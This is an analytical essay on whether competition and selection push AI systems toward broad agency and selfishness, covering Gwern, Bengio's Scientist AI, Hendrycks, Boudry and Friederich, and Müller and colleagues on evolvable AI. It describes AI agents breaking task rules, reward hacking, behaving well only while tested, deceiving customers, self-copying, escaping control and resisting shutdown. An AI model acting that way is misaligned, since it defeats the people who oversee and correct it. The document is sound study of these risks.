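Gwern's argument about intelligence begins with the observation that some data are more informative than others. Suppose an engineer wants to find the temperature, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a material fails. She would need about a thousand tests at random temperatures to find it to within a degree or so, but only ten if she started at 500 and used each result to halve the remaining range. In general, to reach an error of ε, a learner that chooses its examples may need a number that grows with log(1/ε), while a passive learner needs a number that grows with 1/ε. Gwern cites this result for a toy problem, and the savings in practice may be much smaller.

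The same reasoning applies to other choices. A system can decide which part of a text to focus on, how long to keep computing, or which design to try for its successor. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, first learned to predict moves from records of human games. It became superhuman only after playing against itself and exploring positions missing from those records.

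Gwern also offers a proof that the best agent performs at least as well as the best tool, since an agent could always choose to only answer questions, as a tool does. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help. It also compares only performance and doesn't count any harm the agent might do while it learns.

Developments since 2016 support part of Gwern's argument. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, where software can check an answer. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, attributes many of the gains on METR's chart to code interpreters, automatic checking and other software around the model. He means this as a caution against crediting larger models, but it fits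 Gwern's argument well, because a model that can run its code and see it crash has information that a model limited to predicting text doesn't have.

Acting has helped less where feedback is poor. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Language models also learned a great deal by passively predicting existing text before anyone trained them to act. Gwern partly allows for this, calling reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch.

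Gwern's most ambitious claim is that AI systems will become better by helping to design AI. METR sent four researchers to Anthropic for eleven weeks to study this. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), they concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggesting that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. The claim is plausible, but outsiders can't yet check it.

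A larger problem with using this argument to predict broad agency is that Gwern counts almost any choice as an action, including a network's choice of which words in a sentence to weigh most heavily. The evidence that such choices improve performance is strong, and nearly all language models now make them. But most of this evidence concerns choices that require only bounded agency. A model that picks its next training example, for instance, hasn't acquired a goal beyond the task.

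### Telling a workflow from an agent

Many products that companies sell as agents may also be closer to tools. In a system for handling refund requests, for example, a program passes each email to a language model, which picks out the order number. The program looks up the order, another model drafts a reply, and an employee approves it. A programmer set these steps and their order in advance, so the system is a workflow, even though its models do skilled work. In an agent, the model decides what to do next based on what it has just found. McKinsey's respondents described their own companies' systems, so its adoption figures probably include both workflows and agents.

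A log of what the system did over many tasks will often settle which it is:

| Question | Workflow | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the order of the steps? | A programmer, in advance | The model, during the task |
| What happens when a step fails? | The system stops or follows a prepared alternative | The model looks for another route to the goal |
| How much do similar cases differ? | Little | Sometimes a lot, depending on what the model finds |
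| Who decides that the work is done? | The program | The model, perhaps subject to a check |

Testers could get better evidence from an experiment than from a log, for example by taking the order database offline and watching what happens. A workflow would report an error or do whatever its programmer had prepared for that case, while an agent might search old emails for the same information or ask the customer for it. Many products fall in between, such as a fixed sequence with one step in which a model can work freely for an hour.

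Drexler's picture of limited components, with people setting the goals and reviewing the results, describes many of these products well. It's less clear whether a system built from limited components is itself limited. Suppose one model proposes a change to a program, another criticises it, and a third runs the tests, and they repeat this until the tests pass. Each model only answers the request it is given, yet the whole system keeps pursuing a goal and works around obstacles, so it passes the experiment for agency.

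Gwern goes further and suggests that Google Maps has turned into a "secret agent". Google presumably runs constant experiments on its users and keeps the changes that increase use. Drivers who follow the directions also alter the traffic that the software then measures. The example shows that feedback can steer a product toward a goal its users never chose. But Google's staff choose what to measure and which changes to keep, so much of the agency belongs to the company.

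Neither the log nor the database experiment shows whether an agent is bounded, because neither tests how it responds when someone withdraws a permission or cancels its task. Even with a narrow assignment, models in SemiAnalysis's cybersecurity trials broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 attempts. Buyers therefore can't infer an agent's limits from its job description, although breaking rules within a task isn't the same as broad agency.

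### Could a non-agentic Scientist AI compete?

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and colleagues have proposed a way to keep advanced AI from being an agent at all. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they describe a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories that could account for the available data. Another would answer questions by weighing what each theory predicts:

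chance of an answer = sum, over all theories, of (chance of the answer if the theory is true × chance that the theory is true)

Suppose engineers ask the system whether a cracked bridge will fail this year. It gives a 70% chance to a theory that puts the risk of failure at 10%, and a 30% chance to another that puts it at 60%. It should answer 25%, the weighted average. If it adopted the likelier theory, it would answer 10% and sound far too confident. Bengio and colleagues want training to reward accurate probabilities and never an answer's effects on the world, so that the system has nothing to gain from manipulating the person who asked.

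A Scientist AI would face both of Gwern's objections if it competed directly with agents. It could help researchers work out which experiment would be most informative, which would recover some of the benefit of choosing data, but someone else would have to run the experiment. A customer who wanted a program repaired would still have to make the repair. The design would compete best where the customer needs only an answer, such as a medical diagnosis or a hypothesis about a new material, and where a confident mistake would do more harm than a delay.

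Bengio and colleagues also propose using the Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acted, the guardrail would estimate the chance that the action causes harm and block it if the chance was too high. Developers would sell it alongside agents, and an automatic check avoids most of the delay that a human reviewer adds. False alarms could still make it unpopular. If the guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions and a task takes 200 of them, only about 13% of tasks will finish without an interruption. For 90% to finish uninterrupted, it could wrongly block only about one harmless action in 2,000.

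The separation that Karnofsky relied on can also be reversed. Anyone with a good enough question-answering system could ask it which action would best achieve a goal, have a program carry out that action, report the result and ask again. Developers already turn language models into agents in much this way. So a Scientist AI might survive commercially but do little to reduce the number of agents, unless laws or customers required its use as a guardrail.

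Developers and buyers favour agents over tools, but the agency they pay for is bounded. They want longer tasks finished with less supervision and at a lower price. Companies openly train for this, so this kind of agency is designed rather than emergent. Adoption figures and time horizons can't show whether training for long tasks also produces broad agency.

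## Does competition make AI systems self-interested?

The agents that companies buy and build today mostly work on assigned goals. Hendrycks expects competition to change that. His 2023 argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures people would otherwise use to decide which systems survive.
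2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and the special conditions that produce altruism in nature won't hold between AI systems and people.
3. The most influential AI agents will therefore probably be selfish.

Hendrycks's conclusion is about the whole population of AI systems, so one careful company wouldn't disprove it. He accepts that some developers may build altruistic agents, but he expects others to build less altruistic agents that outcompete them.

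### What counts as selfish

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish when it increases the spread of a system's own information, often at the expense of others. The system need not intend this. A lion that kills a rival's cubs can mate sooner with their mother, so genes that promote such killing become more common, although the lion knows nothing about genes. Similarly, Hendrycks writes that an AI that takes over a task and leaves a person without a job is often behaving selfishly without any intent.

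That definition covers much more than broad agency. Spreadsheets, for example, spread through offices partly by replacing clerks, but they have no goals. The conclusion that worries Hendrycks follows only if selection favours more specific traits, and he names deception, power-seeking, self-preservation and weak moral constraints.

He starts with the instructions that companies give their agents. One company might ask an agent to design its next car and add the rule "don't break the law". A less scrupulous rival might change the rule to "don't get caught breaking the law". Hendrycks expects the rival's agent to do better because it has more options. It can still act lawfully whenever that works best, and it gains whenever an offence would pay. In simplified form, an offence pays if

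profit from the offence > chance of getting caught × size of the fine

If an offence brings in $100,000 and the authorities catch one offender in twenty, the fine has to exceed $2 million to make the offence unprofitable on average. Weak constraints therefore help an agent only where enforcement is poor and customers don't punish the company.

The agent in this example breaks the law for its owner's profit, and it might stop as soon as the owner told it to. Competition of this kind could fill a market with agents that harm outsiders but have no agenda of their own.

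In Hendrycks's scenario, agents then escape their owners' control because oversight fades. People check an agent's work carefully at first, but stop after months or years without having to correct it. They give it vaguer tasks, along with access to bank accounts, authority over other AI systems and the power to hire and fire. Companies that hold back lose ground to competitors that don't. Some agents also become harder to switch off, and a system tied into a firm's daily operations is more likely to survive than one the firm could remove in an afternoon. Eventually AI systems design their own successors, and people lose their influence over the next generation's aims.

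Ordinary software can also be hard to switch off. Firms keep old payroll systems for years because replacing them would be disruptive, and the systems have no desire to survive. Drexler would call this a tropism. Being hard to remove would be evidence of broad agency if an agent worked to make itself so, for example by persuading its operators in one job after another that an off switch was a liability.

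Hendrycks compares generations of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero later learned chess from the basic rules by playing against itself. Large language models then had abilities that their developers discovered only after release. At each step, developers accepted less transparency in return for better performance. This history supports the claim that competition can reduce people's understanding and control of AI, but it doesn't show that AI systems became more selfish.

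### Would AI systems cooperate with people?

Natural selection also produces cooperation, and Hendrycks considers whether the same causes would make AI systems considerate toward people. For example, some animals help others that are likely to return the favour. An AI far more capable than any person would gain little from human favours, so he expects this kind of cooperation to last only while people are useful to it.

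Animals also help their relatives. According to Hamilton's rule, a standard result in biology, selection favours such help when

*r* × *b* > *c*

Here *b* is the benefit to the recipient, *c* is the cost to the helper, and *r* measures how closely they are related. Since *r* is effectively zero between a person and an AI system but close to one between two copies of the same model, Hendrycks expects any favouritism toward kin to work against people. He makes a similar argument about competition between groups. Such competition can reward loyalty within a group but tends to make groups more vicious toward each other, and groups made up only of AI systems might do better than mixed ones.

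Hendrycks considers it folly to bet humanity's future on the hope that very intelligent systems will work out for themselves that harming people is wrong. He argues that this hope depends on three assumptions: reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people, and AI systems that know them will act on them.

Dogs are gentle with people because people decided which dogs would breed. Hendrycks doubts that people can select AI systems as effectively. Developers may reward the wrong thing. For example, an agent trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly through the same three targets because this earned more points than finishing the course. Testing can also reward concealment. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that lowered their emissions only during official tests. Similarly, an AI agent that recognised a test could behave well until it was over.

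He therefore proposes countermeasures beyond better scores. One is a "moral parliament", in which an AI simulates delegates for several moral theories and follows the outcome of their negotiations, so that no single theory controls it. Others include an artificial conscience, tools for inspecting an AI's internal plans, coalitions of AI systems that restrain selfish ones, and regulation. He warns that they all have flaws. Even a system built to report its beliefs honestly might evolve to believe that its harmful plans were harmless. He recommends combining the measures so that they compensate for each other's flaws.

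### Cowen's request for a model

In April 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen complained in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* that Hendrycks had offered a string of verbal arguments where a model would have been far more useful. Evolutionary biology and economics both have many models, and Cowen wanted one that included two facts: people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least in the early days, and people can offer AI systems contracts, as they do with employees whose work they can't fully observe.

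The first fact matters because few people look for ruthlessness when they hire an assistant. Cowen allowed that some users might want it, perhaps in finance, and said the main question was how much ruthlessness people will seek in the agents that work for them.

The mathematics that Hendrycks relies on leaves this question open. He appeals to the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

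change in the average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w* × Δ*z*)/*w̄*

In this equation, *z* is the amount of the trait in each system, *w* is the system's fitness, *w̄* is average fitness, and Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between a system and its successors. The first term is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term covers changes during copying, including those developers make on purpose.

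Suppose half of all agents are selfish. If each selfish agent leaves 1.2 copies and each of the others leaves one, selection alone raises the selfish share to about 55%. But if developers also retrain the new versions and remove the trait from a tenth of the selfish copies, the share falls to about 49%, slightly below where it started, even though selfishness had the higher fitness. The equation is true of any population that leaves successors, so it doesn't determine whether selfish agents will have more copies or how much of the trait developers will remove. Those are the human choices that Cowen wanted the model to include.

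His point about contracts is weaker. Economists have shown that an owner can get the best possible work from an agent that doesn't mind risk, for example by charging it a fixed fee and letting it keep the rest of what its work earns. Such a contract works only if the agent wants the earnings. A coding assistant without goals of its own has no use for them, and one with such goals might profit more by cheating.

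### Breeding and blind selection

In 2024, Boudry and Friederich developed the point about human preferences into an evolutionary argument. They used a framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, which places populations in a "Darwinian space". Each dimension is one way a population can be more or less like the textbook case of evolution. One dimension is how accurately individuals copy themselves. Another is how smooth the fitness landscape is. On a smooth landscape, small changes usually make small differences to success, so a population can improve step by step. A third is how much an individual's success depends on its own characteristics.

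Hendrycks's example of web browsers shows why the third dimension matters. He describes browsers as evolving to suit their users, but also notes that Microsoft's monopoly helped Internet Explorer by preventing users from removing it. When a browser spreads for that reason, its success is little evidence of which features users prefer. AI products may also spread because their makers already have customers or business deals, which would weaken selection on the systems' own traits.

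Boudry and Friederich think the most important dimension is how far intelligent agents direct the process. People direct AI development by deciding which changes to try and which results to keep, and the second decision matters more. A breeder could produce gentle dogs from purely random mutations by choosing which puppies would have offspring.

Critics accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of natural selection partway through his argument. He uses Lewontin's minimal conditions, which cover breeding as well as life in the wild, to show that selection applies to AI. But his examples of selection producing selfishness, such as lions and parasites, are organisms that no breeder controls. Hendrycks says in an appendix that the difference between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance, but it matters for predicting which traits will spread. This objection defeats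 the general inference from competition to selfishness. It doesn't defeat Hendrycks's more specific argument about weak constraints, which concerns what human buyers might reward.

Biologists usually define domestication by who controls reproduction. By that definition, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. According to the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, AI systems are more thoroughly domesticated than cats, because people decide which models to develop, approve and release. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself with small variations. Boudry and Friederich don't equate domesticated with safe, however, and a weapon that an army selects for lethality is also domesticated.

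### Does market competition preserve human choice?

Human control of copying would offer less protection if competition forced everyone to choose systems that nobody wanted. Boudry and Friederich answer this concern with the history of aviation and nuclear power. Safety standards in nuclear power rose, although critics had predicted that competition would weaken them, and nuclear power now causes few deaths per unit of energy. Airlines compete partly on their safety records. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the resulting settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

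The comparison shows that competition doesn't always make technology more dangerous. It applies less well to AI systems that conceal a problem or harm someone other than the buyer. A plane crash is obvious and kills the airline's own customers. If an AI sales agent misleads the public and raises its owner's profits, the owner may never learn about the deception, or may not object. Regulators also did much of the selecting in aviation and nuclear power, so the record supports regulated competition more than markets alone.

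Boudry and Friederich discuss two further differences between nuclear reactors and AI. Nuclear regulators can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, while a general-purpose AI could go wrong in countless ways. Engineers also understand reactors far better than the inner workings of AI models. Boudry and Friederich reply that wide use will also bring many kinds of testing, and that breeders managed for thousands of years without understanding genetics. They admit that such breeding sometimes went wrong, as when a potato variety turned poisonous because a dormant gene became active again. These accidents don't require selfishness, but they show that selecting for one trait can produce a different one.

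An agent that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich grant this, but argue that it can't explain where the selfishness came from, since an agent without selfish aims would have no reason to hide them. A Darwinian explanation would also need the deception to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. The first objection counts against the claim that evolution alone explains deceptive AI, but it is weaker if training or imitation of human writing can supply the first selfish aim, because selection would then only have to preserve it.

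Boudry and Friederich's reassurance is conditional. They would expect many of the traits that Hendrycks fears if AI systems began copying themselves with variation and competing for computing power and money without supervision. Their example is Domingos's imaginary Robotic Park, a walled jungle in which millions of robots fight for control of the factory that builds their offspring. They can't rule out that someone might set up such a contest deliberately, or that human error might release AI systems into one. They add that highly intelligent systems might prefer to design their successors, in which case evolution would no longer be blind, even though people had lost control of it.

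### Evolvable AI

In an April 2026 paper in *PNAS*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels introduced the term *evolvable AI* for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. According to the abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, current trends may soon produce such systems. Müller and colleagues distinguish breeding from an ecosystem scenario, much as Boudry and Friederich distinguish domesticated from feral AI, but they consider the ecosystem scenario a nearer prospect than Boudry and Friederich do.

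Tierra, an artificial-life simulation from the early 1990s, is an ecosystem of small programs that copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. No person scores them. In Boudry's summary, the programs evolved parasitism, including parasites of other parasites, as well as deception and arms races. A Tierran parasite saves space by leaving out the copying instructions and using a neighbour's. The programs were far too simple to plan anything, so exploitation doesn't require intelligence or intent. However, nobody was trying to get useful work out of them.

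Müller and colleagues argue that some current AI research is moving toward this kind of evolution. Their most advanced example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues described in 2025. The system picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result on programming problems. Versions that do well can become parents. Since the agents write code, a better agent may also be better at producing its own successors. Boudry replies that the system belongs with breeding, because people chose the programming tests and success on those tests largely determines which agents have offspring.

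Comparing the two systems with a commercial product makes the disagreement more concrete:

| | Tierra | Darwin Gödel Machine | A company's coding assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts a new copy | The program itself | The experiment's software | The company or its customers |
| Where variation comes from | Mostly copying errors | A language model that rewrites the agent's code | Retraining by developers, changes by customers |
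| What decides which versions spread | Competition for memory and processing time | Scores on tests that people chose | Company decisions, sales and continued use |
| Access to the outside world | None | Restricted | Whatever customers allow |

Boudry is right that people set the goal in the Darwin Gödel Machine. But the system automates copying and variation, and a careless experimenter could replace its programming tests with a measure such as money earned online. That would make the system much more like an ecosystem without any advance in the technology.

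The paper's main objection to the comparison with domestication is that AI developers select for cognitive capacity, whereas farmers breed cows for better milk, which doesn't make them harder to keep in a field. Müller and colleagues warn, in a passage Boudry quotes, that greater cognitive capacity closes "the very gap that enables human control". The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, adds that thousands of years of breeding have made farm animals easier to control, while selection for intelligence would make AI systems more able and more likely to deceive people and escape.

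A more intelligent system would probably be better at escaping if it tried, but whether it would be more likely to try depends on its goals. The comparison with livestock provides no evidence about those goals.

The paper also argues that AI could become dangerous well before it surpasses human intelligence. The rabies virus, for example, has no intelligence, yet it manipulates the mammals it infects. AI could evolve faster than organisms do, because a system could pass on what it had learned and improve itself by design instead of relying on chance mutations. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks, in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, compares this with the way bacteria pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. A language model might similarly predict which abilities it needed to survive, then find code that provides them. Brooks notes that Müller and colleagues expect less danger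 while people control AI as breeders control animals, but he thinks it will always be possible for AI to escape that control.

### Many breeders with different aims

Boudry responded in May with *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) in *Quillette*, and he condensed the response into a letter that *PNAS* published with a reply in July. The long version, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, addresses the April paper's criticisms one at a time.

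Müller and colleagues object that comparing AI with domesticated animals assumes central control. Anyone can download, modify and share an open-weights model. Users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread, which the researchers consider closer to ecology than to husbandry. Boudry replies that domestication never had central control either, since thousands of medieval farmers shaped crops and dogs through separate and often unconscious choices. He argues that a variety of breeders makes it less likely that all AI systems will evolve toward one selfish type, just as dogs developed in many directions.

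Having many breeders prevents an overall trend only in traits on which they disagree. If half of them want large dogs and half want small ones, their choices don't push the whole species toward either size. But a trait that helps with nearly every purpose could still spread in all the lines. Buyers of coding, legal and sales agents want different skills, but nearly all of them want agents that finish the job, so any trait that accompanies persistence could spread in all three markets.

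The April paper also pointed out that selection continues after a developer releases a model. A company may select for docility, but then a social media platform may select for engagement, criminals for the ability to attack computer systems, and the market for speed over safety. Müller and colleagues argue that these later stages can reintroduce selfish traits. Boudry accepts that the resulting systems could do harm, but not that they would be evolving blindly. He compares them to cigarettes, which have no aims of their own. Tobacco companies designed them to be addictive because that served the companies' aims.

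His comparison fits the criminals better than the social media platform. A criminal who wants an agent to break into computers chooses that trait deliberately. A platform that keeps whichever chatbot holds people's attention may not know why it does. Darwin described something similar, which he called unconscious selection, where people changed a breed by keeping the animals they liked, without planning the result. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention this category as a step between methodical breeding and natural selection. In such cases people control the copying but don't choose the trait, so a chatbot could come to flatter users, mislead them or discourage them from leaving even though nobody intended it to. This falls short of broad agency, but it is one way unwanted behaviour can emerge under full human control.

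### Judging AI by its outward behaviour

In their July reply, Müller and colleagues stand by their warning that tests of outward behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry had already conceded that AI was becoming opaque. In a later response, *What Does AI Want?*, he repeats that breeders worked this way for millennia.

A simple calculation shows where the comparison with dog breeding becomes strained. If a tester runs *n* independent trials and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about

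3/*n*

at the usual 95% level of confidence. After 10,000 clean trials, the system might still fail once in every 3,300 tasks or so. If customers then gave it a million tasks a day, that would mean about 300 failures daily. A dog breeder who misjudges an animal has one dangerous dog, while a developer who misjudges a model may have copied the same fault to every customer. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, and an AI agent that can tell them apart might behave differently in each.

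The two sides also disagree about whether present AI systems deceive anyone. Müller and colleagues say that deception, whether it evolved or came from training, gives AI systems leverage over people, which the systems could use to gain further abilities, including the ability to copy themselves with heritable variation. Boudry thinks the apparent deception is mostly imitation of human stories. He also argues that real deception requires a "locus of interest", something that stands to gain from the lie. A moth knows nothing about the misleading markings on its wings, but the genes for those markings become more common when predators are fooled. In his view, a language model has no such interest once people are using it, because its future spread doesn't depend on how well it deceives them.

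Boudry may have drawn the line in the wrong place. By his own account, deception in biology needs only a feedback loop in which successful trickery leads to more copies. If an assistant falsely reports that its work is finished and the customer renews the contract as a result, the assistant is more likely to stay in use. Training creates a similar loop when a false report earns a high score. The loop can make deceptive behaviour more common without giving the assistant a wish to deceive, much as predators make the moth's markings more common.

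Boudry argues more convincingly that such loops can also run in reverse. He notes that AI companies retrain models that mislead people and select against the behaviour in later releases, so in practice deception seems to lower fitness. He cites Will Rinehart's observation that models have scored better over time on tests of whether they behave as people intend. The strength of this evidence depends on the tests, because a company can remove only the deception it detects, and scores could rise in the same way whether the undetected deception had disappeared or become harder to find.

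### How near is uncontrolled copying?

Müller and colleagues argue that the self-copying seen in recent studies could allow a transition to the ecosystem scenario, even though evolution didn't produce it. Their April paper had asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment", referring to the city of the first known COVID-19 outbreak. Boudry called this overblown because the virus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for an extremely long time, while AI systems have always been under human control. Müller and colleagues replied that he had misread the comparison. They meant that people knew the routes by which a new animal virus could reach humans, and could have restricted them with stricter rules before the pandemic. Boudry doubts that anyone had mapped every route, since many epidemiologists had considered influenza the most likely source of the next pandemic.

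In their reply, Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Since the possible outcomes include the collapse of human society, they want regulators to plan for the worst that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that people have used the principle to block beneficial technologies, including nuclear power and genetically modified rice, causing considerable loss of life and harm to health. He accepts special caution about risks that are catastrophic and irreversible. Both arguments concern what governments should do under uncertainty and provide no evidence about how likely selection is to make AI selfish.

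Rana and Singh suggest a more practical way to judge how close a system is to uncontrolled evolution. They would check an AI deployment for five properties:

- It can create new instances of itself.
- Its instructions, memories, tools or code persist in later versions.
- It can vary them, for example by rewriting its own code.
- Some pressure, such as reward, sales or evading detection, favours certain variants.
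- It has access to an environment such as the internet or cloud computers.

Many commercial agents already have several of these five properties. An assistant that saves notes for later sessions, edits its own tools and can browse the web mainly lacks one of them, the ability to start new copies without permission. Human control over copying may sometimes depend on a few access settings. Having all five would make evolution possible, but it wouldn't show that a population could survive by itself.

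Escaped AI agents might find it difficult to survive. According to *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domesticated animals and plants return to the wild, domestication can make organisms less able to thrive there, though some have done so. A large AI model that escaped would need expensive hardware and a source of money or electricity to keep running. Some of the skills that make agents useful at work, such as finding software faults and managing cloud accounts, would also help them obtain these things, so escaped agents might start with better survival skills than most escaped livestock.

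Both sides consider uncontrolled selection dangerous, and Boudry endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He thinks AI will probably go feral at some point, through accident or malice. He expects a long contest like that between computer viruses and antivirus software, with domesticated AI systems hunting the feral ones. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely eat all their prey. In his earlier essay, he acknowledges that humans are an exception, having driven several large animal species to extinction during the last ice age. He replies that those animals had no intelligent allies, whereas people would have domesticated AI on their side. This defence depends on the domesticated systems staying loyal as they become more capable.

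### Does selecting for usefulness protect people?

The two camps disagree less about the current facts than their rhetoric suggests. Boudry says that people still control which AI systems reproduce, and Müller and colleagues say that evolvable AI may only be in its early stages. Hendrycks's claim that natural selection may come to dominate AI development is therefore a forecast about how much control people will give up, and it could still prove correct.

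They disagree more about whether people protect themselves by choosing useful systems. Boudry's main evidence is chess software, which programmers have selected for strength over several decades. It now plays far better than any grandmaster and has not become harder to control. He argues that a wish to survive or dominate has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. The chess programs show that superhuman ability in one field can exist without any such wish. But they can't affect anything beyond the board, and nobody rewards them for understanding people or obtaining access to computers. They have never had a way to resist control, much less one that helped them win.

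Agents that manage accounts, negotiate and write software are a harder case. Müller and colleagues expect the abilities that make these agents useful to weaken human control, while Boudry expects usefulness and obedience to keep increasing together, as they did in dogs. But dog breeders selected for obedience directly and could see when they had it. If selection for competence also produces unwanted goals, human control over copying will offer little protection, because people will make the copies themselves.

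## Can selection for narrow tasks produce broader agency as a by-product?

Breeders often change traits they did not select for. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* (Zu, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) analyses an experiment on *Brassica rapa*, the species that includes turnips. Researchers selected only for height, breeding one line of plants to be tall and another to be short. The flowers' scents also changed, mostly in the directions that their genetic links with height predicted.

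Broad agency could spread among AI systems in the same way. If it tends to accompany the competence that developers and buyers select for, they will copy it along with the competence. This is the main counterargument to Drexler. It works even if customers don't want ruthless agents and AI systems don't copy themselves, but it requires a reason to expect competence and broad agency to go together.

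### How an unselected trait spreads

The Price equation, which Hendrycks used in his case for selfish AI, also applies to traits that nobody selects. With fitness scaled so that its average is 1, it becomes

change in the average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* × Δ*z*)

The first term is the covariance between fitness and the trait, and the second averages the changes made during copying.

Suppose a company has four coding assistants and rates their broad agency at 1, 1, 3 and 3, an average of 2. It copies them according to how many bugs they fix, which gives them relative fitnesses of 0.5, 1, 1 and 1.5. The company ignores agency when it decides what to copy, but average agency still rises to

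(0.5 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 3 + 1.5 × 3) / 4 = 2.25

The covariance is therefore 0.25. If the company also retrained every copy to have 0.25 less agency, the second term would be −0.25 and the average would stay at 2.

*Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) explains that changes between a parent and its copies affect the average in proportion to the parent's fitness. Removing one point of agency from the copies of the most successful assistant lowers the average by 0.375, three times as much as removing one from the copies of the least successful.

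The Price equation describes a change that has already happened. To predict by-product changes, biologists use an equation that Russell Lande published in 1979:

Δ*z̄* = *Gβ*

- Δ*z̄* lists the change in the average of each trait over one generation.
- *G* is a table (a matrix) containing the heritable variance of each trait and the covariance of each pair of traits.
- *β* lists the selection gradients. A trait's gradient is the extra relative fitness that goes with one more unit of it when the other traits stay the same.

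For task performance (p) and broad agency (a), with variances *V*ₚ and *V*ₐ and covariance *C*, this becomes

change in performance = *V*ₚ*β*ₚ + *Cβ*ₐ

change in agency = *Cβ*ₚ + *V*ₐ*β*ₐ

Suppose performance and agency each have a variance of 1, their covariance is 0.5, and developers select on performance alone, so the selection gradients are *β*ₚ = 1 and *β*ₐ = 0. Performance then rises by 1 and agency by 0.5. To keep agency constant, developers also have to select against it with a gradient of −0.5, which reduces the gain in performance to 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.75. If the covariance were −0.5 instead, selection on performance alone would lower agency by 0.5, so developers would not need to select against agency to stop it from rising.

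In this example, the performance gain is 1 − *C*² if developers hold agency constant. They would lose only 1% of the full gain at a covariance of 0.1 but 81% at a covariance of 0.9, and a company in a competitive market might not accept the larger loss.

Mild selection against a trait may also fail to stop it from increasing. With a covariance of 0.5 and a gradient of −0.2 on agency, agency still rises by 0.3. Something similar happened in *Brassica rapa* after nine generations of selection by bumblebees. Zu and colleagues estimated that direct selection worked against three of the plant's scents, yet all three increased because they were correlated with other traits that the bees favoured.

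Drexler's comparison with a racing car, which has no room for passengers, implies that the covariance is negative, at least when a system loses points for wasted effort. His critics expect it to be positive and large enough to matter.

### Where the biological equation stops fitting AI

Lande's equation has limits even for plants. It predicted that flowers would get larger in the tall line of *Brassica rapa* and smaller in the short line. Instead, they got larger in the short line and hardly changed in the tall one. *G* also changed. After three generations, the heritable variance in height was about 2.8 square centimetres in the tall line, compared with about 23 in an unselected line, so selection had much less heritable variation to act on.

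The equation also relies on normally distributed genetic values, according to *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations*. Broad agency may be distributed differently, with most AI models having almost none and a few having a lot. Developers also choose among a small number of models and deliberately make large changes to them. The equation is therefore a rough guide to developer and market selection and can't supply realistic numbers.

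Training selection departs further from biology because it usually adjusts a single model, so there is no population in which traits could covary. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) shows that natural selection and the common training algorithms nevertheless share a basic form. Each multiplies a slope, which points toward better performance, by a "metric" that changes the size or direction of the step. In biology the metric is the covariance matrix, which natural processes set, whereas in machine learning people choose the metric when they choose an algorithm.

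The simplest algorithm is gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the score. For a small step of size *η*,

change in agency ≈ *η* × (∇*A* · ∇*P*)

Here ∇*P* lists how much a small increase in each weight would raise performance, and ∇*A* does the same for agency. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. For example, a model might have only two weights, each of which raises performance by 1 per unit. The first weight also raises agency by 1 per unit, and the second has no effect on agency. A step that increases each weight by 0.1 raises performance by 0.2 and agency by 0.1. If the second weight lowered agency by 1 per unit instead, the two effects on agency would cancel.

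In training, this overlap between the two lists plays the same role as the covariance. It depends on the task and the model's current weights, so it can change from one step to the next. Developers can influence it more than a breeder can influence *G*, because they can change the tasks or use an algorithm that rescales the steps. They can also estimate the overlap by training a model on one behaviour and testing it for others.

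A single number for agency also hides an important difference between traits. Persistence might correlate strongly with performance on long tasks, while resistance to correction might correlate with it weakly or negatively. Showing that training strengthens persistence is therefore not enough to show that it produces broad agency.

### Do long tasks require wanting?

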